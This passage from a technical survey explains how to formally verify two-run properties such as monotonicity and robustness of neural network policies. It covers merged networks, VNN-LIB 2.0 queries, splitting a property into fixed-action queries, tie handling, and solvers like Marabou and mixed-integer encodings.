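Solvers are often easiest to use when the condition involves a single output. A final linear layer with weight matrix [−I I], where I is the identity matrix, can subtract the first copy's outputs from the second's. For the toy policy, this layer turns six logits into three differences. It adds no ReLUs, and multiplying it into the layer before it keeps the network from getting deeper.

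These differences are enough if the property is about the size of a numerical gap, such as whether Aurora's mean falls by more than some amount. The reversal property also needs the two means. For a policy that takes an argmax, the differences are not enough, because the same differences can occur whether or not the action changes. From x = 3.0 to x = 3.1, the toy policy's logits change by 0, 0.1 and −0.2, and the action stays high. From x = 3.1 to x = 3.2, they change by the same amounts, but the action drops to mid.

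The gap between logits within one run determines the action. At 3.1, the high logit is 0.2 above the mid logit, and at 3.2, the mid logit is 0.1 above the high logit. A linear layer can output these gaps as easily as the differences between runs, but writing its matrix requires first choosing which action should have the largest logit in each copy.

### Merging the copies into one file

Most neural network verifiers read the network from an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which stores a model as a graph of operations, and the query from a file written in VNN-LIB, the specification language used in the verification competition VNN-COMP. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB supports only one network per query, with inputs named X_0, X_1 and so on, and outputs named Y_0, Y_1 and so on.

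The usual workaround is to merge the copies. A script loads the ONNX model twice, renames the parts of the second copy, adds an operation that computes x + s, joins the outputs and saves the result as a new model. The toy query bounds X_0 and X_1, which stand for x and s, and compares outputs Y_0 through Y_2 with one another and Y_3 through Y_5 with one another. Any verifier that can handle the merged graph can run this query.

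Building extra material into the network is common. One competition benchmark, on predicting solutions to power-flow problems, puts sines and cosines into the network because version 1.0 of the query format cannot express them. Another, on safety certificates for controllers, combines the certificate, the control policy and the model of the controlled system into one network.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to merging the copies because the solver cannot share bounds across them and the file it verifies is not the one that runs in deployment.

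In the toy pair, a range computed for h1 over inputs from 0 to 4 also holds for h1′, but a merged file doesn't mark them as the same unit, so an ordinary solver does the work twice. It could detect the match by comparing weights, but only if it were programmed to. Roy and colleagues expect a drastic efficiency gain from sharing, though they give no timings. Knowing which units match also helps tighten the bounds on the difference between the runs, which may well save more computation than avoiding the repeated work.

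The objection about deployment affects proofs more than counterexamples, because one can still check a counterexample on the deployed policy. If the merging script drops a bias or subtracts s instead of adding it, a proof holds for a different function. Comparing the merged model with two runs of the original on random inputs should catch such mistakes and takes very little compute.

### Declaring the copies in VNN-LIB 2.0

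Version 2.0 lets one query declare several networks, each with its own inputs and outputs. The user assigns an ONNX model to each declaration when starting the solver, not in the query itself, so the deployed file can be used unchanged.

A declaration can state how its network relates to an earlier one:

- "equal-to" means that both declarations use the same model file. Their inputs and outputs must match in shape and number type. A second file that computes the same function does not qualify.
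- "isomorphic-to" means that the two models have the same graph but may have different weights, as after retraining. The shapes must match but the number types need not, so a network can be compared with a version that uses lower-precision numbers.

If neither statement is present, the two networks can be entirely different, as the toy policy and its baseline are. A network that a statement refers to must not have such a statement itself, which rules out circular references.

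Here is the toy policy's query for a drop from high to mid, without the format version line that opens every complete file.

```
(declare-network base
  (declare-input x real [1])
  (declare-output y real [3]))

(declare-network perturbed
  (equal-to base)
  (declare-input x2 real [1])
  (declare-output y2 real [3]))

(assert (and (>= x[0] 0.0) (<= x[0] 3.8)))
(assert (and (>= (- x2[0] x[0]) 0.0)
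             (<= (- x2[0] x[0]) 0.2)))
(assert (and (>= y[2] y[0]) (>= y[2] y[1])))
(assert (and (>= y2[1] y2[0]) (>= y2[1] y2[2])))
```

Indices start at zero, so y[2] is the high logit of the base run and y2[1] is the mid logit of the perturbed run. The last two assertions make these the winning logits. The values x = 3.1 and x2 = 3.2 satisfy all four assertions, so the query is feasible.

The names follow the published grammar, which allows only letters, digits and underscores, although one of the paper's examples calls a network "f-copy", with a hyphen. The two sides of a comparison must have the same number type. A constant on its own has no type, so every comparison must contain at least one variable.

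The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Many solvers do that anyway, although deployed networks run in rounded arithmetic. Roy and colleagues want the query's writer to accept the risk of this mismatch explicitly. With a type such as float32, the query would refer to the rounded computation, and its subtractions would be rounded in the same way.

The only variables in this query are the inputs, outputs and hidden values of declared networks, so the slack s has no variable of its own and appears as the difference between x2 and x. The solver therefore receives the slanted strip instead of the box and has to handle the link between the inputs itself. With a merged file, the user has already handled that link by choosing x and s as inputs. Version 2.0 has the advantage of keeping the deployed file and the information that the copies match, but the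 solver has to do more.

### Support among the 2026 competition tools

Solvers can adopt version 2.0 gradually. Its standard command-line interface lets a tool indicate that it accepts only single-network queries. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file used a construct they didn't support.

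Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. Two of those four, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu, use the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The competition report does not yet describe them, but their names suggest that the first is a monotonicity comparison and the second compares networks that share a graph. Each has 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

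Six of the 13 tools appear in the extended track's ranking. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, scored the full 600 points, so no tool beat it on any of the six benchmarks. It may still have left some instances unsolved, because scores are relative to the best tool. According to its developers, third-placed PyRAT can handle queries with several networks because its relational domains track how values depend on one another. CORA entered only the two aircraft benchmarks in this track and scored 158 of a possible 200 points, so it must have solved a good share of the instances that the best tool did. SobolBox could still read only version 1.0.

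So at least a few tools can take a paired query in the new format. The others still require the two copies to be merged into one network. The organisers plan to move the competition entirely to version 2.0 next year.

### Circuits and replacement networks

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by identifying what its internal parts do. Two works from 2026 use paired networks to check such explanations.

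*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses paired networks to verify circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to produce a certain behaviour. Researchers usually test one by fixing everything outside it at constant values and comparing its outputs with the full model's on a sample of inputs. Outputs that agree on the sample can still differ after a tiny change to an input. The paper therefore pairs the full model with a copy reduced to the circuit, feeds both the same input, and uses a verifier to check whether their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other throughout a region of inputs. It calls this a siamese encoding. In the terms used here, the slack is zero and the second network is the first with some units replaced by constants.

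For example, removing h2 from the toy policy by fixing it at 0 changes the high logit to 2·h1 − 1.5, which differs from the original by 4·h2. The resulting circuit is exact up to x = 3, but the gap is 3.2 at x = 3.8, so any claim of agreement over the whole region would need a tolerance of at least 3.2.

A second form of the encoding tests the choice of constants. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the units outside it take their values from the full model's run on another input z, which varies over a region. The two copies now have separate inputs, but the circuit takes some of the full model's hidden units as input, so the matrices are no longer block-diagonal.

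Finding a small circuit takes many such checks. The basic greedy search tries removing one component at a time and leaves it out if the proof still succeeds, so the number of queries grows linearly with the number of components. An exhaustive version continues until no single component can be removed, and its number of queries may grow with the square of the number of components. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to run these searches on vision models.

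Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, check a different kind of replacement network. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) inside a language model are hard to interpret, so researchers train a replacement with few active units at a time and interpret that instead. One kind, the transcoder, imitates an MLP's output. Another, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the values that the model passes from layer to layer.

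To compare a transcoder with its MLP, Ladner and Althoff feed both the same input and subtract the outputs in the difference layer described above. For a sparse autoencoder, one branch passes its input through unchanged. The verifier then tries to prove that no component of the difference exceeds a bound δ. A binary search is used to look for the smallest provable δ, and attacks on the pair are used to search for the largest difference. The true worst case lies between the largest difference found and the smallest δ proved.

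The typical proven bound for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is below 1. The same changes to the input shift the model's own values by about as much, so the low bound offers only limited reassurance. The proven bounds rise in later layers, but so do the differences that the attacks find, so loose verification cannot fully explain the increase. Training the layer-6 autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds cut the proven bound by about 90%.

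These proofs cover one layer at a time. The verifiers could not follow a set of reworded sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran sample rewordings and, at each layer, used the convex hull (the smallest convex region) of the resulting values. A rewording outside the sample could produce values outside that region, and the bound would not apply to it.

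## Splitting the comparison into queries with fixed actions

The paired network outputs two sets of logits, but the property is about the two actions that argmax selects from them, and most verifiers do not accept argmax. The usual solution is to fix a base action and a perturbed action, then use a solver to search for an input that produces both. Repeating this for every pair of actions that the property forbids determines whether the property holds, apart from a complication with tied logits.

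### Why one list of inequalities is not enough

Most verifiers accept a list of linear inequalities on the outputs, all of which must hold. Such a list describes a convex set, meaning that if two points satisfy it, every point between them does too. The logits that violate a two-run property usually don't form a convex set.

The rule that the action must not drop is violated when the perturbed run chooses a lower action than the base run. For any policy with the actions low, mid and high, no single list of linear inequalities on the logits can cover all these violations and nothing else. With the logits written in that order, base logits of (0, 0, 2) and perturbed logits of (0, 3, 0) are a drop from high to mid. Base logits of (0, 3, 0) and perturbed logits of (2, 0, 0) are a drop from mid to low. Halfway between these two violations, the base logits are (0, 1.5, 1) and the perturbed logits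 are (1, 1.5, 0), so both runs choose mid. Any list of linear inequalities that holds at both violations also holds at this midpoint, which is not a violation.

Fixing both actions removes the difficulty. The policy picks high in the base run if high ≥ low and high ≥ mid. It picks mid in the perturbed run if mid′ ≥ low′ and mid′ ≥ high′. These are four linear inequalities on the outputs of the paired network, and x and s can still take any values within their bounds. With K actions, a query has K − 1 inequalities for each run, or 2(K − 1) in total. That is 10 for Pensieve's six bitrates and 58 for the version of CMARS with 30 allocation levels.

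### The procedure

An invalid pair is a base action i and a perturbed action j that together would violate the property. Zangooei and colleagues automate the following steps in a tool called diffRL.

1. Compute f(i, j) for every base action i and perturbed action j, and list the pairs that the property forbids.
2. For each invalid pair, write one query: is there an x in X and an allowed s such that logit i is at least as large as every other logit at x, and logit j is at least as large as every other logit at x + s?
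3. Run a solver on each query.
4. If any query is feasible, report the property as violated, with x and s as the counterexample. If every query is infeasible, report that the property holds.

The first step doesn't involve the network, because f takes only the two actions as input. If the property restricts x further, as the condition on bandwidth histories did, each query repeats the restriction.

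The actions do not need an order, as long as someone can say which pairs are unacceptable. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) gives the example of a classifier whose designers would tolerate it mistaking a perturbed image of a dog for a cat, but not for a truck. They could put (dog, truck) on the list and leave out (dog, cat).

Aurora needs no list, because its reversal property already consists of two linear conditions, one on each mean.

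### Why the split gives the right answer

The procedure is correct if the property fails exactly when some query is feasible. Each direction has a short proof.

Suppose the property fails. Then for some x and s, the policy chooses an action i at x and an action j at x + s, and the property forbids that combination, so the pair (i, j) is on the list. Since the policy chose i at x, no other logit at x is larger than logit i, and the same goes for j at x + s. So x and s satisfy every inequality in the query for (i, j), and that query is feasible.

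Now suppose the query for an invalid pair (i, j) is feasible, with solution x and s. Then logit i is at least as large as every other logit at x, and logit j is at least as large as every other logit at x + s. If neither run has a tie for the largest logit, the policy must choose i at x and j at x + s, so the property fails.

Only the second proof needs the condition about ties. If every query is infeasible, the first proof shows that the property holds, however the policy breaks ties. A feasible query may be a false alarm if its solution involves a tie. Zangooei and colleagues describe the decomposition as logically exact, which is true except when there are ties.

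### How many queries there are

Number the actions from 0 to K − 1 and suppose that a drop of d or more levels is invalid. A drop of exactly m levels can start from any action from m to K − 1, so there are K − m such pairs. Adding these up for m = d, d + 1, …, K − 1 gives

(K − d) + (K − d − 1) + … + 1 = (K − d)(K − d + 1)/2.

A robustness property also forbids rises of d or more. Each forbidden rise is a forbidden drop with its two actions swapped, so the number of forbidden action pairs doubles.

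| Policy | K | d | Monotonicity queries | Robustness queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy policy | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS, smaller action space | 15 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS, larger action space | 30 | 16 | 105 | 210 |

The monotonicity counts for Pensieve and CMARS match the 6, 28 and 105 invalid pairs that Zangooei and colleagues report. Their general formula would give only 3, 21 and 91, because it permits a change of exactly d. One of their CMARS counterexamples confirms that the experiments counted such a change as a violation, since the allocation moves from 9 units to 1 with d = 8. From here on, d is the smallest change that counts as a violation, so the toy policy's monotonicity property now has d = 1 instead of the d = 0 it had under the formula.

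If d grows in proportion to the number of actions, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of actions. A policy with 100 actions and d = 50 would need 1,275 queries for monotonicity. Even the 210 robustness queries for CMARS would take 35 hours if one solver ran them one after another and each used its full 600 seconds. Zangooei and colleagues argue that this is manageable because policies in their field have few actions. Their other examples are QueuePilot, which manages router queues and has 6 actions, and FIRM, which allots resources to microservices and has 15.

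For robustness, half of the queries are redundant if the property requires both inputs to lie in X. If x and s give a rise from i to j, then starting from x + s and moving by −s gives a drop from j to i, which the slack bounds allow because they are the same in both directions. The queries for (i, j) and (j, i) therefore have the same answer. The general formula requires only the first input to lie in X, so a violation at the edge of X may have no matching violation in the reverse query. Requiring both inputs to lie in X would cut Pensieve's robustness queries from 12 to 6, but it would ignore pairs whose second input lies outside X.

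### The toy policy, with a false alarm

The toy policy, with a slack between 0 and 0.2, has three invalid pairs when d = 1.

The query for (high, mid) is feasible at x = 3.1 and s = 0.2, and this solution is the real fault. High has the largest logit at 3.1, but at 3.3 the logits are 1, 2.3 and 1.9, so the policy outputs mid.

The query for (high, low) is infeasible because high wins only at 2.5 or above, low wins only at 2 or below, and the slack cannot be negative.

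The policy never drops from mid to low, so the query for (mid, low) should be infeasible too, but a tie makes it feasible. Mid needs x to be at least 2 and low needs x + s to be at most 2, and both conditions hold at x = 2 and s = 0, where the low and mid logits are both 1. The solver can therefore count this input as mid in the base run and low in the perturbed run, although the policy itself gives the same answer both times.

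The same is true of other policies. Logits change continuously with the input, so if a policy uses more than one action in a connected region, two of its actions must tie for the highest logit somewhere in that region. When d = 1, the higher action followed by the lower one is an invalid pair, and if the slack can be zero, that pair's query is feasible at the tie. With these inequalities, a solver can therefore prove a monotonicity property with d = 1 only for a policy that chooses the same action everywhere.

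Larger values of d make the problem rarer but don't remove it. Suppose that, as throughput rises, Pensieve jumps from its lowest bitrate to one three levels higher. Those two actions tie at the jump, so the query for a three-level drop is feasible even though the bitrate never drops. For robustness the same tie is usually harmless, because a three-level jump between neighbouring inputs is a real violation anyway.

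Ties are also more likely in solver output than in random tests, because solvers based on linear programming tend to return corner points of the feasible set, where some of the inequalities hold with equality.

### Strict inequalities, tie-breaking rules and margins

The obvious fix is to make every inequality strict, so that the chosen logit must exceed all the others. Every feasible query then gives a real violation. For the toy policy, (mid, low) would need x > 2 and x + s < 2, which is impossible.

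A proof from the strict queries no longer covers inputs with ties. Suppose the toy policy's high logit were 0.5 lower everywhere. It would equal the mid logit at x = 3 and be below it everywhere else. An implementation that breaks ties in favour of the higher action would choose high at exactly 3 and mid just above it. The strict queries would miss this drop, which is real but unimportant.

Writing the tie-breaking rule into the query gives an exact equivalence. If the policy takes the lowest-numbered of the tied actions, action i wins when its logit is greater than those of all lower-numbered actions and at least as large as those of all higher-numbered ones. Every input then satisfies the conditions for exactly one action, and both proofs hold without exception. In the toy policy, mid's logit has to exceed low's in the base run, so (mid, low) requires x > 2 and x + s ≤ 2, and its query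 is infeasible. However, the rule has to match the deployed code, and rounding can turn a small difference into a tie or a tie into a small difference.

Both repairs need strict inequalities, which many solvers don't accept. Athavale and colleagues list Marabou's available constraints, and the only comparisons among them are ≤, ≥ and =.

Ordinary constraints are enough to enforce a margin. They require the winning logit in each run to exceed every other logit in that run by at least m, a small positive number. Any counterexample is then a real violation with a clear winner in both runs. If all the queries are infeasible, no violation exists with a lead of at least m in both runs, but there could still be violations with a smaller lead in either run.

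How much this hides depends on m. A solver that can optimise, such as a mixed-integer solver, can find the largest m for which each query is still feasible. For the toy policy these values are:

| Invalid pair | Largest margin | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (high, mid) | 0.3 | x ≈ 3.07, s = 0.2 | real violation |
| (mid, low) | 0 | x = 2, s = 0 | tie only |
| (high, low) | −0.25 | x = 2.25, s = 0 | infeasible |

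Any margin m up to 0.3 finds the real fault and removes the false alarm. A margin of 0.4 would hide the fault. No single m works in every case, because these values scale with the logits, and rescaling the logits doesn't change the actions.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* computes the margin by looking for the smallest lead a given class can have at which no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Only the base run needs that lead. For the toy policy's high action, with the same upward slack, the value is 0.5, because high leads mid by 0.5 at x = 3 but loses to it at x = 3.2. Athavale and colleagues describe an earlier definition that adds an "undecided" class for inputs whose two highest probabilities are too close, and relaxes the robustness requirement for those inputs.

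It makes sense to start with the plain inequalities. If every query is infeasible, the proof is complete and ties don't matter. If a query is feasible, running the policy twice shows whether the counterexample is real. If it is only a tie, the query needs to be solved again with a margin or a tie-breaking rule. Discarding the tie isn't enough, because the same pair of actions might have a real violation elsewhere.

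The organisers of the 2026 verification competition faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the outputs satisfy theirs only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof. A tie in the toy policy would still count as a full counterexample if the query used ≥, because a tie satisfies that constraint exactly.

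### Other ways to handle the choice of action

Fixing both actions produces many simple queries, while other encodings produce fewer but harder ones. The table gives the number of queries for monotonicity in Pensieve (K = 6, d = 3) and the larger CMARS (K = 30, d = 16). "Complete" here means complete up to ties.

| Encoding | Pensieve | CMARS | What the solver has to handle | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
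| Both actions fixed | 6 | 105 | linear inequalities | yes |
| Base action fixed | 3 | 14 | a maximum or a disjunction | yes |
| One large disjunction | 1 | 1 | 6 or 105 alternatives | yes |
| Binary variables | 1 | 1 | 12 or 60 extra binary variables | yes |
| Some inequalities dropped | 6 | 105 | as few as two inequalities | no |

A disjunction joins all the invalid pairs with "or" in a single query. The competition's format allows this because its specifications may be disjunctions of conjunctions. The solver could reuse some work across the alternatives, such as bounds on the hidden units that hold for all of them. But it can report a proof only after ruling out every alternative, so one hard pair can make the whole query time out. The user may then not learn that the other 104 were settled. Separate queries keep those partial results. They can also run in parallel and on different solvers,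 which helps because Zangooei and colleagues found that solvers often succeed on different queries.

Binary variables let the solver choose the actions itself. For each base action i, a variable aᵢ is 1 if the policy chooses i and 0 otherwise, and exactly one of them is 1. The constraint

Lᵢ ≥ Lₜ − M(1 − aᵢ) for every t

forces logit i to be the largest when aᵢ = 1. When aᵢ = 0, it has no effect, provided that M is at least as large as any gap between two logits. Variables bⱼ do the same for the perturbed run. The number of the base action is then the sum of i·aᵢ, and a drop of d or more becomes one linear inequality:

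Σ i·aᵢ − Σ j·bⱼ ≥ d.

This suits mixed-integer solvers, which already use binary variables to represent ReLUs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used such a solver to verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, though for properties around a fixed input.

The weakness appears when the solver starts, as such solvers do, by relaxing the problem so that the binary variables can take fractional values. In the toy policy, M = 2.5 is large enough. At x = 2.2 and s = 0, the logits are 1, 1.2 and 0.9, and the policy chooses mid in both runs. But the relaxed problem can set the base run to half mid and half high, and the perturbed run to half low and half mid. The average action then falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which counts as a drop of one level. To rule this out, the solver has to branch on the binary variables, and it ends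 up fixing the actions one by one. Fixing them beforehand does the same splitting outside the solver and lets tools without integer variables handle the queries.

Fixing only the base action is a compromise. For monotonicity, only the K − d highest actions can drop by d or more, so there are K − d queries. Each query covers all the forbidden perturbed actions for its base action, which requires a disjunction or a constraint on the maximum of several logits.

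Athavale and colleagues use this approach for classifiers, where every change of class is a violation. For each class i, their query requires logit i to equal the maximum in the base run and to differ from the maximum in the perturbed run. With ten classes, this takes 10 queries instead of the 90 needed for all ordered pairs. Marabou doesn't support "differs from", so they split it into "less than" and "greater than". Logit i can never be greater than the maximum, so only "less than" can hold, and it has to be strict. Every input satisfies "less than or equal to", so using that instead would make the query feasible for any class that the network ever chooses. In a solver without strict inequalities, this encoding therefore always needs a margin, whereas fixing both actions goes wrong only at ties.

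The query for a pair (i, j) can also use fewer inequalities by keeping only the comparison between i and j in each run. If no input satisfies the shorter list, none satisfies the full one, so proving the shorter query infeasible is enough. If the shorter query is feasible, the full one may still be infeasible. For (high, low) in the toy policy, the shorter query is feasible at x = 3.6 and s = 0.2, since high scores 1.3 and low 1 at 3.6, while high scores 0.9 and low 1 at 3.8. Mid scores far above both in each run, so the policy chooses neither high nor low, and the full query is infeasible.

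The shorter query may not be faster, either. Zangooei and colleagues extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to use the output inequalities to tighten its bounds on hidden units while dividing up the input range. They report a substantial improvement, which they attribute to each query having many inequalities that must all hold at once. Dropping most of these inequalities would deprive such a solver of useful information, but the shorter query is a reasonable first pass for a solver that bounds only one output at a time.

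### Property reduction in DNNF, DNNV and Agate

Properties were split into queries before the technique was applied to policies. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a general version, implemented in the tool DNNF. The tool negates the property and rewrites the result as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each consisting of linear inequalities joined by "and". Each alternative becomes a separate problem. The paper proves that the original property holds exactly when none of these problems has a violation. For a comparison of two actions, the alternatives are the invalid pairs, so the equivalence proved above is a special case of this theorem.

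DNNF then turns each problem into a question about a classifier. It adds a layer with one ReLU per inequality, which outputs zero if the inequality holds and the size of the breach if it doesn't. The final layer adds these up. For the toy policy's (high, mid) query, the sum is

ReLU(low − high) + ReLU(mid − high) + ReLU(low′ − mid′) + ReLU(high′ − mid′).

At x = 3.1 and s = 0.2, all four terms are zero, so this input violates the property. At x = 3 and s = 0.1, the last term is 0.2 because the policy still selects high at 3.1. The query is infeasible if the sum of the terms is positive everywhere. Tools that can only check whether a classifier's answer stays the same can also check this by comparing the sum with a constant output of zero.

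Adversarial attacks, which follow a network's gradient to change a classifier's answer, can also search for a violation by pushing the sum towards zero, without a full verifier. On 100 problems involving networks that steer a car, attacks found 82 violations and the verifiers found 33, all of which the attacks had also found. Attacks can never prove a query infeasible, but they take little computation, so they are a useful way to look for violations first.

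The tool could also compare two networks by merging them into one. Shriver and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, one with more than 588,000 neurons. They used 91 properties over the whole input range, one stating generally that the networks agree and 90 targeted ones. Ten classes give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different answers, which suggests that the targeted properties were split by pairs of outputs. Attacks found violations, but none of the verifiers could run on the merged networks, so the 2021 study could use the split on them only to find faults.

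*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) applied the same reduction to verifiers. DNNV translates a network and a property into the input format of any of 13 verifiers, and splits or rewrites the property when the chosen verifier doesn't support it directly. Of the 223 combinations of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work, DNNV raised the number that did from 68 to 166.

Both tools replace the strict inequality z < b with a non-strict one, requiring z to be at most the largest number below b that the computer can represent. Shriver and colleagues note that this works for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers, which have no largest number below b. For a comparison of two logits, b is zero, and the largest single-precision number below it is about −1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. That gap is far smaller than the error a typical linear-programming solver tolerates on each constraint. The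 replacement is therefore correct in theory for floating-point arithmetic, but it is unlikely to stop such a solver from returning a tie, because that requires a margin larger than the solver's tolerance.

David Shriver entered a successor, Agate, in the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it uses a similar transformation to DNNF but puts all the subproblems into a single model, so it is closer to the one large disjunction. Such a model could take the minimum of the individual pairs' sums, which is zero exactly when at least one pair is feasible. Agate runs an adversarial attack in parallel with a simple complete method that splits the input range.

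Agate finished last of the 13 tools in the regular track, with a score of zero. It proved 254 properties, but 955 of its answers were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples contributed to this, and Shriver has since fixed it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether one combined model is better or worse than separate queries. Agate also could not read strict inequalities at the time, so users would have needed a margin to exclude ties.

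## Solving one query: SMT, mixed-integer and branch-and-bound methods

With both actions fixed, a query contains only linear inequalities and ReLUs. In the toy policy's query for (high, low), two of the four output inequalities are enough to decide the answer. In terms of the hidden units, they are

h1 − 4·h2 ≥ 1.5 (high is at least mid),
h1′ ≤ 1 (low′ is at least mid′).

They require x ≥ 2.5 and x + s ≤ 2, so the query is infeasible, as before. A solver has to determine this without a table of the policy's linear pieces.

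### Sixteen patterns, of which five occur

A ReLU is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the region. In the toy pair, all four are.

| Unit | Input to the ReLU | Range |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | x − 1 | −1 to 2.8 |
| h2 | x − 3 | −3 to 0.8 |
| h1′ | x + s − 1 | −1 to 3 |
| h2′ | x + s − 3 | −3 to 1 |

Four unstable ReLUs give 2⁴ = 16 conceivable activation patterns, but only five of them occur.

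| Where | h1 | h2 | h1′ | h2′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + s ≤ 1 | off | off | off | off |
| x ≤ 1 < x + s | off | off | on | off |
| x > 1 and x + s ≤ 3 | on | off | on | off |
| x ≤ 3 < x + s | on | off | on | on |
| x > 3 | on | on | on | on |

The other eleven are impossible. Some have h2 on while h1 is off. Others have a unit on in the base run and off in the perturbed run, which a non-negative slack rules out. Trying all 16 is easy here, but a Pensieve pair with 896 ReLUs has up to 2⁸⁹⁶ patterns, so every practical method has to rule out many at once.

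### Case analysis in Marabou

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for some kind of arithmetic. Marabou, the SMT-based tool that Zangooei and colleagues used, grew out of Reluplex. According to *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020), Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first ignores the link between them. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, then searches for values that satisfy all the other constraints.

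For the query (high, low), the solver might return x = 0, s = 0, h1 = 1.5 and zero for the other hidden units. All four output inequalities hold, but the input to h1 is −1, so its output should be 0. The solver can repair this by setting h1 to 0, which violates high ≥ mid, or by raising its input to 1.5, which moves x to 2.5. In the second case, h1′ should be at least 1.5, above its limit of 1. Because a repair can violate another constraint, after a set number of repairs to the same ReLU (20 in the original Reluplex), the solver splits the problem into a case where the ReLU is off and a case where it is on.

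Splitting on h1 settles the query:

- If h1 is off, high − mid is at most −1.5, so the base run cannot choose high.
- If h1 is on, x is at least 1. Then x + s − 1 is at least 0, so h1′ is on too. The two inequalities now require x ≥ 2.5 and x + s ≤ 2, which is impossible.

The solver never has to split on h2 or h2′. If it had started with h2, the "on" case would have closed immediately, because x ≥ 3 makes h1′ at least 2. The "off" case only gives x ≤ 3, which leaves h1 undecided, so the solver would still have needed to split on h1.

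The order matters far more in larger networks. Wu and colleagues choose the ReLU whose polarity is closest to zero. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, the polarity is (l + u)/(u − l). A polarity near zero means the range is balanced around zero, so the two cases are more likely to be equally hard. In the toy pair, the polarities are 0.47 for h1, −0.58 for h2, 0.5 for h1′ and −0.5 for h2′, so the rule picks h1 by a small margin.

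General SMT solvers also learn from contradictions by recording the combination of choices that led to each one and avoiding it from then on. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Marabou doesn't do this and present NeuralSAT, a verifier that does. On one hard benchmark, learning and restarts together increased the number of problems NeuralSAT verified by 53%. Paired networks seem well suited to this technique. In the toy pair, "h1 on, h1′ off" is always impossible, so one recorded clause would exclude it from every branch.

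Case analysis on ReLUs is complete because, in the worst case, it tries every activation pattern. If the solver times out before finishing, the answer is unknown, no matter how many cases it has closed.

### Searching with the sum of infeasibilities

Repairing one ReLU at a time can cycle without reaching a solution. The sum of infeasibilities measures how far a candidate solution is from satisfying all the ReLUs. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the distance from the off phase is h and the distance from the on phase is h − z. The measure adds up the smaller of these two distances for each ReLU. Provided every h is at least 0 and at least its z, the total is zero exactly when every ReLU is satisfied.

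Taking the smaller distance makes the total hard to minimise directly. Marabou's search, called DeepSoI, therefore picks a phase for each ReLU, which makes the total linear, and minimises it by linear programming. If the result is above zero, it changes a ReLU's phase and tries again, sometimes accepting a worse total to escape a local minimum. After enough failed attempts, the solver goes back to splitting, so the overall method remains complete.

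The query (high, mid), which has a real violation, shows how the search works. Suppose the query requires a margin of 0.1 to exclude ties. One candidate is x = 2.9 and s = 0, with h1 and h1′ at their correct value of 1.9, h2 at 0 and h2′ at 0.125. The output inequalities all hold, but the input to h2′ is −0.1, so its output should be 0. The candidate's value for h2′ is 0.125 from the off phase and 0.225 from the on phase. The off phase is closer, but no solution with h2′ off meets the margin, so the total cannot reach zero. With h2′ switched to the on phase, the linear program can move to x = 3 and s = 0.2, where every ReLU is correct and the action drops from high to mid.

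*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) compared this search, DeepSoI, with the Reluplex procedure in Marabou on 990 problems. DeepSoI solved 730 and Reluplex solved 263. On one set of 90 traffic-sign problems, both solved all of them, but Reluplex took 62,590 seconds in total and DeepSoI took 13,456. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) extended DeepSoI to all the piecewise-linear activation functions that the tool supports. This version also computes guaranteed ranges for the units by default and can use the commercial solver Gurobi to solve its linear programs.

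### Split-and-conquer

Marabou can also divide a query into parts and solve them in parallel. Zangooei and colleagues ran it in this mode, called split-and-conquer. The procedure that Wu and colleagues describe is short:

1. Divide the query into as many parts as there are processors, and give each part a time budget.
2. If any part is feasible, stop and report the counterexample.
3. If a part runs out of time, divide it into four and give each new part 1.5 times the old budget.
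4. If no parts remain, report the query as infeasible.

A call that times out shows only that its part of the query was hard. Wu and colleagues prove that, on an infeasible query, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out when each division makes four parts. The share of time wasted on these calls can be larger, because each one uses its whole time budget.

The procedure is complete if the underlying solver is complete and the parts cover the whole query. On five hard infeasible queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its running time fell in proportion to the number of cloud workers until there were more than a hundred, by which point the runs took only a few minutes.

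### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program has linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the encoding that Tjeng and colleagues used needs one binary variable a and four constraints:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

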